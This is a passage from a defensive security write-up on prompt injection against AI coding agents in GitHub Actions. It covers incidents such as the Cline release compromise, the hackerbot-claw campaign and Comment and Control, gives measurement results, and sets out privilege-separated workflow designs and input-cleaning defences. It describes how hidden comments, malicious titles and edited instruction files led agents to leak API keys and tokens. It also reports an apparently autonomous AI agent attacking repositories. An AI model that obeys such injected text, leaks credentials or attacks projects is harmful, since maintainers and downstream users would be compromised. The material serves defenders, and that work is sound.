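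On 17 February somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. According to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the version was available for about eight hours. Cline then revoked the right token and published a security advisory. It had already told Khan that its slow response to his first report was unacceptable.

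The unauthorised release is certain, but how the intruder first got in is unconfirmed. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) presents the attack as an exploit of the flaw that Khan disclosed. But Khan found that nightly runs had failed between 31 January and 3 February, before he had published anything, in a way that suggests a poisoned cache. He calls the triage agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it, and SafeDep says that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. GitHub's cache rule of June 2026 now blocks the cache link between the triage and nightly jobs.

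### hackerbot-claw, late February 2026

Days after the Cline release, an account named hackerbot-claw attacked seven public repositories. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. InfoQ (2026) reports that it ran its code in five of them. It stole a repository token from `awesome-go`, a widely used list of Go software, and the token could be used to push commits and merge pull requests. The theft was confirmed, but no AI agent on the project's side was involved. The bot exploited the old "pwn request" mistake in the project's workflow, and its other successes also came from conventional workflow flaws.

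Its attacks on AI agents were less successful. In one repository it tried configuration-file injection by changing the `CLAUDE.md` that an AI reviewer read. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* lists no stolen token there. At the monitoring company Datadog, it opened two issues for a triage agent that ran on `claude-code-action`. The issues contained instructions to label every issue in the repository and make the attacker's account an owner of the code. According to sysdesign-wiki's *When an AI agent came knocking* (2026), which summarises Datadog's account, Claude identified the issue as malicious and said it would continue its normal triage. Datadog still hardened its systems further, which was sensible because Claude had run Khan's code in every one of his attempts on the same action.

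### Comment and Control, April 2026

The security engineer Aonan Guan, helped by Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, attacked agents from three vendors, as SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports. Guan called the method Comment and Control, after the "command and control" servers that attackers use to direct hacked machines. This attack needs no such server, because the instructions arrive in a GitHub title or comment and the stolen credentials leave in a GitHub comment or commit.

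Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which looks for security flaws in pull requests, put the pull request's title into its prompt. Guan opened a pull request with a malicious title, and the action posted the Anthropic API key and the repository token as findings in a comment. Anthropic rated the vulnerability 9.4, or critical, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*. OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection* notes that GitHub doesn't give secrets to pull requests from forks by default, so an outsider could only steal them from a project that had chosen the privileged trigger.

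Issues have no such restriction, and the attack on Google's action for Gemini CLI began with an issue. The agent posted its Gemini API key in a public comment. Google paid a bounty of $1,337 and, according to a copy of Guan's post on ThreatCluster, credited five researchers. The five include Neil Fendley and Liu, who also wrote the paper of the same name with other colleagues.

The third target, GitHub's Copilot agent, had the most protection. It takes an issue that somebody assigns to it and writes a pull request. A maintainer therefore had to hand it the malicious issue, but the instructions were hidden in an HTML comment. Besides the defences in the model and the prompt, GitHub had built three layers around the agent:

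- environment filtering, which keeps credentials away from the commands the agent runs
- secret scanning, which looks for recognisable credentials in what the agent sends out
- a network firewall, which limits the destinations it can reach.

All three failed, and four credentials were leaked, including the repository token and one for Copilot's own service. A firewall is especially weak against this kind of attack because the agent needs access to GitHub to do its job, and the attacker can read the results there.

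GitHub first called the finding a "previously identified architectural limitation", but later reopened the report and paid $500 (Techzine). The description is fair enough, since the credentials were on the same machine as an agent that read a stranger's text. But identifying the limitation earlier hadn't protected anyone who assigned such an issue. In March GitHub had published plans for a firewall for Actions and secrets with a narrower scope.

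### Microsoft's report, June 2026

By the spring, Anthropic was removing credentials from the environment of Claude's shell commands, and it turned this protection on automatically when outsiders could start the agent. Microsoft found that the protection didn't cover Claude's file-reading tool, which ran inside the agent's own process. That process still held the Anthropic API key.

Microsoft's researchers tested this in a lab, with the gate open to outsiders and the protection on. They planted instructions like those that could arrive in an issue or comment, and the agent read the key and printed it. Claude would normally refuse to reveal a credential, and GitHub masks those it recognises, but neither safeguard worked. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April 2026, and on 5 May Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that blocks the tool from reading the sensitive system files.

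Microsoft had begun this work after seeing injection attempts in public repositories. One attempt targeted a fork of a large documentation project, where an agent could search the files, read them and open pull requests in response to any new issue. An issue disguised as a feature request led the agent to add an invisible image tag to a page and open a pull request with the change. If someone had merged it, the page would have run a script in visitors' browsers and sent their session tokens to the attacker. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test which attacks work, and it reports no victims.

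Researchers have kept finding such flaws. In August, Novee Security demonstrated attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex that began with a public issue, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. In the Codex attack, one agent run could leave a file that steered a second agent. The vendors issued fixes, but Novee found similar set-ups in more than 100 public repositories. GitHub's own agent product was also vulnerable. In *GitLost*, Levi used a public issue to extract data from an organisation's private repositories.

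### Radware's two counts, autumn 2026

The security company Radware found at least 83 malicious issues, pull requests and comments in 61 public repositories, most of them posted within 43 minutes on 1 September. Each hid a command in an HTML comment. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026), a summary of a report in *The Register*, explains that the command runs only if a workflow pastes the text into a shell script. This was classic script injection, so the 83 items don't measure attacks on AI agents, although they resemble the prompt injections described above. Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases but couldn't tell whether anyone had altered code.

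*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026), a separate study by two Radware researchers, did measure attacks on agents. They searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to an agent. They looked for hidden text because a search for phrases typical of prompt injection had mostly turned up coincidental matches and people discussing the subject. After filtering the results with two language models and checking every remaining item by hand, they found 2,281 pieces of text meant for an AI.

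Only 43 of these were attacks on somebody else's agent, about one attack per 3.3 million items. Two thirds were notes that projects had left for their own agents, for example to hand over a task. These notes are also risky because anyone who can comment can forge one, and in ten projects they recorded approvals or skipped checks. The rest mostly set the tone or language of an AI reviewer, or kept agents away from parts meant for people.

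The attacks were rare but well targeted. More than half were aimed at a maintainer's triage, review or CI agent, and one in five named that agent's real tools or output fields, so the attacker had evidently read the workflow first. One issue from July 2026 looked like an ordinary bug report to Gemini CLI's maintainers, but hidden text told the agent that finds duplicate issues to copy the repository token to a place from which a later step might leak it. According to Head Topics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*, 44% of the attacks sought credentials and 44% targeted the repositories of large vendors such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

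Nakibly and Babo then replayed the 43 attacks offline against five models. Four carried out none of them. The fifth, a small, fast model of the kind suited to bulk triage, carried out eight (19%). These results can't show how many of the original attacks worked, because the targeted projects may have used other models and permissions. The count of 43 is also a minimum, because the researchers searched issues and pull requests only for HTML comments. They would have missed an injection in visible text, like the issue title that Khan used against Cline.

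| Case | Entry point | Authority within reach | Effect | Missing boundary | Response and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptPwnd | Issue text | Gemini key, cloud token, writable repository token | Demonstration: two test credentials written into an issue | Credentials in a job that reads and publishes strangers' text | Google fixed the workflow in four days |
| Bot exception in `claude-code-action` | Issue or pull request opened by any bot | Write access to code and workflows | Demonstration: possible takeover of the action and its users | Caller gate didn't check a bot's permissions | Anthropic fixed it in four days and paid $4,800 for this and related flaws |
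| Cline | Probably an issue title | Shared cache, and through it the publishing tokens | Confirmed harm: unauthorised release, up for about eight hours | Release job trusted files from a triage job | Cline acted after publication, but first revoked the wrong token |
| hackerbot-claw at Datadog | Two issues | Triage agent | Attempt: Claude refused | Strangers' issues could start the agent | Datadog hardened its systems |
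| Comment and Control | Pull-request title, issue text, hidden comment | API keys and repository tokens | Demonstration: credentials leaked from three vendors' agents | Credentials within reach of an agent that can post to GitHub | Google paid $1,337; GitHub paid $500 and planned narrower secrets and a firewall |
| Microsoft's report | Issue, pull-request or comment text | Anthropic API key | Demonstration: key leaked in a lab | File reader ran outside the sandbox | Anthropic blocked the sensitive files within a week |
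| Radware's September campaign | Hidden commands in issues, pull requests and comments | Whatever the workflow's shell could reach | Attempts: evidence of execution in two cases | Strangers' text pasted into a shell script | Left to each project |

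## How should reading, deciding and writing be separated?

Most of the credential leaks described above happened in a single job that read untrusted text, held a credential and could publish the result. Privilege separation splits this work so that the part that reads untrusted text has no permission to change anything. Two short rules from 2025 can help a designer decide where to split it.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

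In June 2025 Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", published *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could leak the data. An attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into sending them private data, so Willison advises people never to combine the three. He distrusts products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. One of his examples of the trifecta is GitHub's own connector for AI agents, a single tool that could read issues filed by strangers, open private repositories and create pull requests that exposed what it found there.

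Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) followed in October. Its model was a rule for programmers of the Chromium browser, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*. Code may combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version for agents applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

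- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session gives the model a fresh context window, without the earlier text. If an agent needs all three properties in one session, Meta says it must not operate autonomously. At a minimum, a person must approve its actions or another reliable check must validate them.

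| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Theft of private data | The most serious results of prompt injection, including theft and harmful actions |
| Access that counts | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| Outward ability that counts | Communication that could carry data out | Any external communication or change of state |
| If an agent needs all three | Don't build it | Supervise it |

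The two rules give different results for an agent that reads issues on a public repository and can push code to it, but cannot access any secrets. The trifecta is incomplete because there is no private data to steal. Under the Rule of Two, the agent has all three properties: it reads untrusted input, has access to a sensitive system (the repository), and can change that system by pushing code.

A Chromium programmer who must handle untrustworthy input with high privilege can switch to a safer language, but nobody has an equivalent for language models. According to Willison's *New prompt injection papers* (2025), researchers from several institutions, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90% of the time. An agent that reviews strangers' pull requests has to process untrustworthy input (property A), so it has to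 give up either access to sensitive systems and private data (B) or the ability to change state and communicate externally (C).

### Where both rules fall short for a reviewer

A reviewer on a public repository might be able to comment on and approve pull requests but have no secrets on its machine. An attacker who wants a false approval rather than data can still get one from this agent, even though the trifecta is again incomplete. A maintainer could reasonably conclude that the reviewer has A and C but not B. Meta says that an injection then has "no meaningful impact", but the agent doesn't need access to secrets to give a false approval.

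Willison welcomed the Rule of Two because it covers harmful actions as well as data theft. He later added a note to *New prompt injection papers*, objecting that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy input and the ability to change state as safe. He argued that this combination can do harm without any private data, but that an exception for it would make the rule less simple.

One could answer that the right to approve changes makes the repository a sensitive system, so the reviewer has all three properties and needs supervision. Whether the reviewer needs supervision therefore depends on how the maintainer classifies its access, which requires knowing everything the job can reach. If Cline's maintainers had moved the Anthropic API key out of their triage job, the job would have seemed to have only A and C, but it could still have reached the publishing tokens through the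 shared cache.

Meta also names problems that the rule doesn't cover, such as excessive privileges and misinformation in the agent's response. It considers misinformation a less serious result of injection, which may be fair for an email assistant, but misinformation from a reviewer is a successful attack because the response is all the reviewer produces.

Starting a new session doesn't necessarily help either. If one agent reads the pull request and a second agent with an empty context window reads the first one's summary, that summary can still contain the attacker's instructions.

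The rules are still useful for rejecting bad designs. For example, a reviewer that runs in one job with a model key and a writable token breaks both. Microsoft recommends the Rule of Two for CI and applies it to what the agent can reach and do through its tools. Splitting the work between jobs makes the rule much easier to follow.

### A reviewer in four jobs

The following sketch shows the permissions of a reviewer that only leaves comments. It omits the steps within each job.

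```yaml
on: pull_request_target

permissions: {}            # no access unless a job lists it

jobs:
  collect:                 # fetch the diff as text
    permissions:
      contents: read
      pull-requests: read

  review:                  # run the agent on that text
    needs: collect
    permissions:
      contents: read

  validate:                # check the findings with a fixed script
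    needs: [collect, review]
    permissions: {}

  post:                    # publish the findings that passed
    needs: validate
    permissions:
      pull-requests: write
```

The sketch uses the privileged `pull_request_target` trigger because `post` needs a writable token. None of the four jobs runs the contributor's code, so the design avoids the trigger's usual danger.

The collect job runs a fixed script that fetches from GitHub the diff of the exact commit named in the event and saves it as a text file. If the contributor pushes another commit, a new run reviews it. The script never checks out the contributor's branch. It also records which files and lines changed and passes this list on as a job output, which the agent's job can't alter.

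The **review** job checks out the default branch and adds the diff as a file. The agent's software therefore loads the instruction file that the maintainers accepted, and a contributor's edit to `AGENTS.md` appears only as lines in the diff. However, the agent sees the surrounding code as it was before the change. If it needs complete new versions of the changed files, `collect` can save them as text under neutral names so that the agent's software doesn't mistake one for an instruction file.

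The agent has no tool for commenting. It writes a list of findings, each with a file, a line number and an explanation. This is a staged write, in which the agent only proposes a change and a separate job checks and applies it.

**Validate.** An ordinary script checks the proposal. A second model would be a poor choice here because the attacker may have influenced the text it would read. The script can enforce rules such as these:

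- The proposal has the expected format, with a limited number of findings of limited length.
- Every finding refers to a file and line in the list from `collect`.
- The text contains no HTML, images, links or mentions of other users and bots.
- The proposal can't request an approval, a label or a merge.

If any check fails, the script should discard the whole proposal, because repairing it would give the attacker another program to exploit. The job has no access to the repository, so an attacker who used a bug in the script to run code there would gain very little.

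**Post.** The last job posts the findings as a comment on the pull request. It takes the pull request's number from the event and never from the agent, which avoids the fault in Google's labelling example. It also treats the findings as data and doesn't paste them into a shell command.

GitHub has no permission that covers only comments, so `pull-requests: write` also lets the job edit or close pull requests. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) says more generally that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. Here, the fixed script in `post` and GitHub's setting that stops workflows from approving pull requests have to limit what the job does.

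GitHub's own agent product, GitHub Agentic Workflows, has a similar structure. According to InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026), the product's protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs that a maintainer adds.

### What a hijacked agent can still do

Suppose an attacker completely controls the `review` job, including the model's answers and every command on the machine. They can't push code, merge anything or change another pull request, because the token in that job can only read. They can't reach the writable token, which GitHub creates later for a different machine. But they can still do the following:

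- **Falsify the review.** The attacker can leave out the vulnerability they planted or invent problems in good code. A well-formed lie passes every check in `validate`.
- **Give harmful advice.** A comment could recommend an insecure setting or a malicious package. It could also contain instructions for another agent that later reads the discussion.
- **Leak what the job can read.** This doesn't matter much for public code. In a private repository, the attacker could hide pieces of source code in the wording of the findings. The length limit slows this down but doesn't stop it.
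- **Use up resources.** The agent can make model calls and keep the runner busy until it reaches a limit.
- **Use the network.** Without further restrictions, the attacker can send data anywhere and download more tools.

Only the false review and the bad advice depend on text that a person will read. A maintainer can limit their effect by treating the agent's comment as one opinion and never counting it as an approval. The others depend on what else is on the machine, starting with the model key, and where the machine can connect.

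### Getting a model key to a stranger's pull request

The `pull_request` trigger is safer, but it doesn't give the job the model key that the agent needs to start. The `pull_request_target` trigger can provide the key, but a hijacked agent can then look for it, and for any other secret the job uses, on the machine running the job.

Restricting the command line doesn't solve this, since Microsoft obtained the Anthropic key with a file-reading tool. The key doesn't have to be in a file either. In May 2026, attackers compromised `actions-cool/issues-helper`, a popular action for managing issues, and their code took credentials from the memory of the process that runs the job (The Hacker News, *Popular GitHub Action Tags Redirected to Imposter Commit to Steal CI/CD Credentials*, 2026). Hiding secrets in the logs gives little protection, because code in the workflow can still read them and print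 them in another form, as Houwing notes.

**A proxy** keeps the key away from the agent by receiving the agent's requests, adding the key and forwarding them to the provider. The simplest version runs on the same machine under a different user account. This protects the key only if the agent can't get administrator rights, since an administrator can read another program's memory. GitHub's runners grant those rights by default, so OpenAI's action removes them before starting Codex.

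A proxy on a different machine gives better protection, but it needs a way to identify the jobs it should serve. GitHub can issue each job a short-lived, signed identity token through OpenID Connect, which the proxy can verify. The `review` job would then need the `id-token: write` permission, which lets it request a token but not change the repository. A hijacked agent could also request a token, so no cloud account or other valuable service should accept this workflow's identity.

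The proxy should allow only the necessary model and requests, and cap the spending for each run. An attacker can still waste that budget but can't steal the key and use it for months. Microsoft also recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, and alerts for new addresses, traffic spikes and unfamiliar requests. With separate keys, maintainers can revoke one without stopping everything else.

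However, the proxy alone doesn't make the safer trigger usable. A run from a fork under `pull_request` can't normally get an identity token, and the contributor controls its workflow file. If the proxy accepted such runs without identification, anyone could use it.

**A second workflow** can use secrets that the first cannot. The first runs under `pull_request`, tests the contributor's code and saves the results. When it finishes, GitHub's `workflow_run` trigger starts the second from the default branch. The second workflow can have the key and a writable token, and the agent can then read the test results.

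The contributor could have changed the first workflow, so the second must treat everything the first saved as untrusted. That includes any pull request number in a saved file, which the second workflow should instead work out from the commit in GitHub's event record. The second workflow has privileges and still runs an agent on a stranger's text, so it needs the four jobs and the proxy as much as the single workflow does.

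**Maintainer approval** depends on the workflow trigger. GitHub can hold a fork's `pull_request` run until a maintainer approves it, but the approved run still gets no secrets. A `pull_request_target` run starts without approval even when the contributor is a stranger, as 三木 (2026) points out in *GitHubに広範なサプライチェーン攻撃 500以上の不正PRで認証情報取得に成功した例も*. A project that wants approval for these runs has to add it, for instance by keeping the model key in an environment that requires a reviewer.

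Approval should apply to one commit, because an approval label may stay in place when the contributor pushes a different change. Meta warns that people may confirm approval requests blindly, and a maintainer who approves thirty runs a week will probably do so eventually.

| | What it solves | What remains | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | The agent never holds the key | Budget abuse, and fork runs need a privileged trigger | A service to run and secure |
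| Second workflow | Contributor's code and secrets stay on separate machines | The agent still reads untrusted text in the privileged workflow | Two workflows, with untrusted files between them |
| Maintainer approval | Strangers can't start the agent on their own | The agent reads the same text with the same access after approval | A delay for every contribution |

A public project that wants automatic reviews for everyone can use the four jobs with a proxy, and add the second workflow if the agent needs test results. Approval makes more sense for agents with more authority, such as those that write code.

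### Who may start the agent

A caller gate is a rule about whose issue, comment or pull request may start the agent. Without one, an attacker can try many projects with little effort. In spring 2026, a campaign called prt-scan used six accounts to send more than 500 malicious pull requests to projects with `pull_request_target` workflows, 475 of them within 26 hours. The security company Wiz put its success rate below 10%, and most of the targeted projects were protected by precautions they had taken (三木). The campaign targeted ordinary workflows, but trying the same attack on agents that anyone can start would take just as little effort.

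A good gate checks the caller's repository permissions. The January flaw in `claude-code-action` arose because its gate accepted any bot without checking the bot's permissions. The check must also run outside the model. It only establishes who started the agent, so the agent is still exposed to a stranger's text when a maintainer asks it to summarise an issue.

A gate that admits everyone with write access can work correctly and still admit an attacker using a stolen account. A campaign called wfx-loot began on 10 November 2026 with stolen credentials for 4,837 GitHub accounts, which the attacker used to look for write access in 61,764 repositories. Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti* reports that the attacker then planted malicious workflows and stole secrets from at least 1,835 targets. The secrets the attacker sought included keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Gemini.

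GitHub's workflow execution protections now let administrators control who can run workflows separately from who can write to the code, as Smith (2026) explains in *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI*. An organisation could therefore let many people propose and merge changes but allow only a few to start a powerful agent.

A gate is a poor fit for the four-job reviewer because the reviewer is meant for contributions from people the project doesn't know. It therefore has to be safe enough for anyone to start. If a maintainer would be alarmed to see a stranger start it, the job has too much access.

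### Tokens on disk, caches and releases

GitHub's checkout action normally leaves the repository token on the runner's disk so that later steps can fetch or push code. An agent with only a file-reading tool can then read the token. Setting `persist-credentials: false` prevents this, and the checkout in `review` should use it because the agent doesn't need to contact the repository again.

A stored token can also leak without an agent if a job saves its whole working directory for later use. Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42 found tokens in the saved build files of projects owned by Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division (Houwing). The setting removes only one copy of the token, though, because every action in the job still receives it.

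Restricting a workflow's token permissions doesn't protect the cache. Khan demonstrated in 2024 that an attacker could use a workflow with no secrets and read-only access to the repository to plant files in the cache, then use them to attack a release workflow. Attackers did this to Ultralytics, a popular computer-vision library, that December. They opened a pull request with a malicious branch name, which a workflow pasted into a shell command. They then poisoned the cache, and the project's release workflow restored the files and published two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. The attackers published another two with an upload token that nobody had revoked (Houwing). The attack on Ultralytics needed no AI agent, but Khan's route through Cline's triage agent also used the cache to reach a release workflow.

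GitHub's June 2026 cache change closes this route for workflows that outsiders can trigger. It's still sensible for a release job to restore no cache and to build from a clean checkout of the accepted code, because a cached file saves a few minutes but a poisoned release can reach every user. The job also shouldn't use files saved by the review workflow. Publishing credentials belong in an environment that only the release workflow can use. If the project supplies its own runners, it should run reviews and releases on different machines and wipe the review machine after each run.

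### What an egress allowlist adds

An egress allowlist limits a job to a list of approved network destinations and blocks all others. In the attack on `issues-helper`, the malicious code sent stolen credentials to a domain the attackers controlled. An allowlist without that domain would have blocked the upload, even though the code had already read the credentials. It would also have hindered the attack earlier, because the code first downloaded a runtime to run on.

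The list has to be short to be useful. The agent in `review` needs the model proxy, and the runner needs GitHub's own services. Neither needs general web access or package registries, because `review` doesn't build the code. The firewall should also control DNS lookups, since an attacker can hide data in the names being looked up.

An attacker can still receive data through an allowed destination, as happened with GitHub in Comment and Control. The four-job design reduces this risk by giving the agent a token that can't write, but a hijacked agent could still write using a token the attacker supplied. A firewall that checks only the destination's name would allow requests with either token. Data can also leak through job logs, which anyone can read in a public repository.

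The model provider's address has the same weakness. Every customer uses it, so a hijacked agent could upload data to the attacker's account there. This is another reason to let the agent connect only to the proxy, which should discard any key the agent sends and use its own.

Where the project sets the allowlist also matters. The wfx-loot attacker edited workflow files and could easily have removed an allowlist defined in one. An allowlist set for the whole organisation or on the runner's network would remain in place after that edit.

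### What GitHub changed in 2026

GitHub has shipped several protections that support this design, but two important ones were still only plans when it announced them in March.

| Area | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Block on `pull_request_target` by default in public repositories | Announced, with permanent enforcement due on 2 December 2026 |
| Who may run workflows | Rules about people and events, separate from write access | Shipped |
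| Suspicious runs | Automatic hold in public repositories until someone with write access approves | Shipped |
| Checkout | Block on common ways of fetching a fork's code under `pull_request_target` | Shipped in June |
| Cache | No writing to the default branch's cache from workflows that outsiders can trigger | Shipped in June |
| Third-party actions | Lockfiles that fix the exact version of each action | Preview on 14 October, general release on 28 October |
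| Repository token | Read-only default | Shipped in 2023, only for new organisations and repositories |
| Secrets | Narrower scope | Planned in March |
| Network | Firewall for Actions | Planned in March |

GitHub started the new trigger rule in a mode that only reports which runs it would block. It scheduled two-hour trials on 9 and 16 November, in which blocked workflows would fail with an error message. Maintainers can allow `pull_request_target` for particular workflow files, so a project can permit its four-job reviewer without permitting every other use of the trigger. The rule doesn't apply to GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run themselves.

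IlSoftware.it's *GitHub blocca Actions sospette con nuovo sistema di approvazione manuale* covers GitHub's automatic hold on suspicious workflows. GitHub hasn't published the criteria or the error rate, so a maintainer can't tell which attacks the hold would catch. A separate setting, `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout`, turns off the checkout protection. The four-job reviewer doesn't need this setting because `collect` fetches the diff as text.

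Lockfiles protect workflows against changes to the actions they use. The attackers who took over `issues-helper` moved every version tag to their malicious code, so a workflow that referred to the action by version would run that code the next time it started. Only workflows that named the full identifier of a known good commit were safe (The Hacker News). A lockfile records these identifiers while the workflow keeps its readable version names. GitHub (2026) cautions that locking an action doesn't show that it's safe.

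A locked version also misses security fixes until someone updates it. This matters for agentic actions, which have needed frequent fixes. A project that locked `claude-code-action` in early January 2026 and never updated it would have kept the flaw that let any bot start the agent. GitHub's update service, Dependabot, can propose updates to locked actions, but the maintainers still have to review and merge them.

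The planned firewall would give GitHub's runners the egress allowlist that the `review` job needs. Until it's available, maintainers have to use a third-party tool or run their own machines. Narrower secrets would help a project keep the model key away from its other workflows. Neither feature would change the repository token, so older projects still have to limit it themselves.

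## How far does cleaning the input help?

Splitting a reviewer into four jobs limits the damage a hijacked agent can do. Cleaning the input is meant to prevent the hijack by changing or checking a stranger's text before the agent acts on it. Deterministic cleaning applies a fixed rule, such as deleting every HTML comment, and gives the same result every time. Probabilistic cleaning uses a model to distinguish instructions from data. It sometimes fails, and how often depends on the attacker.

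### What fixed rules remove

Attackers have often hidden instructions in HTML comments, so deleting comments is an obvious defence. In the RoguePilot attack, described by The Hacker News, a hidden comment in an issue could make GitHub's Copilot agent leak the repository token when a developer opened an online workspace from that issue. Deleting comments before the agent reads the issue stops this attack however the attacker words it. Attackers then have to write their instructions where a maintainer might see them.

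The rule also deletes the hidden notes that some projects leave for their own agents, but those are easy to forge and should be kept elsewhere anyway. The rule shouldn't apply to the diff, because in a project that builds web pages, an HTML comment may be part of the product, and deleting it would hide a change from the reviewer.

Isbarov and colleagues mention an earlier attack on code editors that hid instructions from human reviewers using zero-width characters and characters that control text direction. But deleting every zero-width character would break some emoji and cause spelling errors in Persian and several Indian languages. In a diff, a script should replace each invisible character with a visible code, because that character may be what the reviewer needs to find.

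A length cap limits the cost of a run and stops attacks that depend on volume, such as repeating an instruction hundreds of times. It doesn't stop short attacks such as Khan's on Cline's workflow, which fit in an issue title. A cap can also cut off the end of an error log, where the useful line often is. A silent cap on a diff is dangerous because an attacker could fill the first part with harmless changes and put the vulnerability after the cut. The posted review should therefore list whatever the agent didn't read.

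Passing event text to a script through an environment variable loses nothing, but it protects only the shell and not the model.

The most useful rule for pull-request review is to load project instructions only from the base branch, where the maintainers have already accepted them, as the four-job reviewer does. An honest contributor who improves `AGENTS.md` loses very little, since the new text takes effect after the merge. Deleting every Markdown file from the checkout is cruder, and it caused one of five ordinary tasks to fail in a live test by Isbarov and colleagues. Blocking a list of known file names is weaker, because vendors keep adding new kinds of instruction file, and settings for ordinary tools can contain instructions too.

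### Why plain, visible text gets through

All these rules depend on features a program can recognise without understanding the text, such as a comment marker, a character code, a length or a file's origin. Ordinary sentences in the visible part of an issue have no such features.

A filter that examines only characters can't distinguish a legitimate instruction from an attack with the same wording. For example, a project's contributing guide might include an instruction for reviewers to run the full test suite before they answer, and a stranger might put the same sentence in a pull request. The agent may follow the instruction in the guide but shouldn't follow the one in the pull request, which could make it execute the stranger's code. The filter either lets the attack through or deletes legitimate text.

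A list of suspicious phrases has the same problem. Attackers can rephrase, and honest people use the phrases when they report or discuss prompt injection, as Nakibly and Babo found.

Attackers rely mainly on wording. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) sorted the entries in a public attack competition into 27 strategies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, lists these strategies, and only one of them is encoding or disguising the text. Most of the others make a request sound acceptable, for example by claiming authority, inventing an error that the agent has to fix or giving a plausible reason.

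### Marking the untrusted text

If characters can't separate the two sentences, perhaps the model can, once it knows where each one came from. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) of Microsoft proposed three ways to tell it, which they called spotlighting, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the untrusted text.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, so that the mark runs all the way through.
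- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can decode.

In each case, the prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text.

Hines and colleagues tested defences against prompt injection on 1,000 documents, each containing a simple instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents without protection, the injection worked about 60% of the time. A warning in the prompt barely helped. Adding delimiters halved the rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero.

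Datamarking is poorly suited to code, as the researchers note. In Python, for instance, the spaces at the start of a line are part of the program. Encoding leaves the code intact, but GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse at its tasks when it had to decode the text first. With delimiters, an attacker who knows the markers can write the closing one and continue outside the marked passage. In a public repository, anyone can read the markers in the workflow file. A script could prevent this forgery by choosing a random marker for every run, but the model might still follow instructions inside the marked passage.

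Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test of spotlighting in which marks were inserted into emails every eight characters. Google found that the marks helped mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected text, and less by showing the model whose text it was reading. An attacker can presumably search for wording that still works with the marks inserted.

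### Classifiers

An injection classifier is a separate, usually small, model that scores text for signs of injection. Developers train it on harmless texts and known attacks, and other software blocks any text that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless contributions. Security and AI projects would be affected most, because their bug reports can look like attacks.

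Attacks are so rare that even a good classifier would mostly raise false alarms. Nakibly and Babo found about one attack per 3.3 million public items. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless item in a thousand, it would raise around 3,300 false alarms per attack. The real number is lower because their count leaves out most attacks in visible text, and a popular target such as Gemini CLI attracts more attacks than most projects. But a maintainer who gets mostly false alarms will probably stop checking them.

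### Training for resistance

Model developers can also train the agent's own model to ignore injected instructions. One method, direct preference optimisation, starts with tasks whose material contains a simulated injection. For each task, the developers supply one answer that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Meta-SecAlign, an open model from Meta, is the best-known example.

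This method needs no extra workflow step and leaves the input unchanged. But it only changes how likely the model is to follow an instruction, which depends on whether the simulated attacks resemble the real ones.

### When the attacker adapts

Many of these defences looked nearly perfect when their developers tested them on a fixed collection of attacks. A real attacker can study the defence and change the attack until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried this in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study of twelve defences that Willison reported on. In their main method, a language model proposes variations of an attack, a program scores the results, and the model uses the highest-scoring variations to write the next round.

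| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's task after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again on a dummy task and flags tool calls that occur in both runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
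| Meta-SecAlign | Model trained on simulated injections | 96% |

With fixed attacks, the success rate had been about 1% for the first two defences and 2% for Meta-SecAlign. In the classifier tests, the attacker had the advantage of seeing the classifier's score after each attempt. An outsider attacking a real project wouldn't normally see that score, but could run an open classifier on their own computer.

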